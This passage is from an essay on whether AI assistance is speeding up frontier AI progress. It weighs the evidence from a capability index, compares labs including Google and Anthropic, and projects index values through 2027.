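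A further rise in the pace of progress would be the most informative result, provided labs also published their growth in compute and staff, because the other causes run out or need ever more chips, whereas AI's help should grow as the models improve. A slowdown would suggest that the acceleration of 2026 came largely from something temporary, but it could also mean that AI's help was real and had stopped keeping up with harder problems.

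Comparing progress across labs would also help, because if AI is the main cause, the labs that get the most from it should pull ahead. That wasn't obvious in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, where Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. This put Google closer to the lead than at any time since February, even though Google DeepMind was reporting no significant speedup from AI. A single month is a weak test, since Google may have made up for this with more compute, and it is easier to follow than to lead. Another year of similar results would be hard to explain if AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic and barely changing it at Google.

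It will take most of that year to tell from the public index whether progress has returned to 14 points a year or continued at the latest pace of 20. Starting from 174 in November 2026, the record would reach 181 by May 2027 at the slower pace and 184 at the faster one, a gap too small to tell them apart. By November 2027, it would reach 188 at the slower pace and 194 at the faster one.
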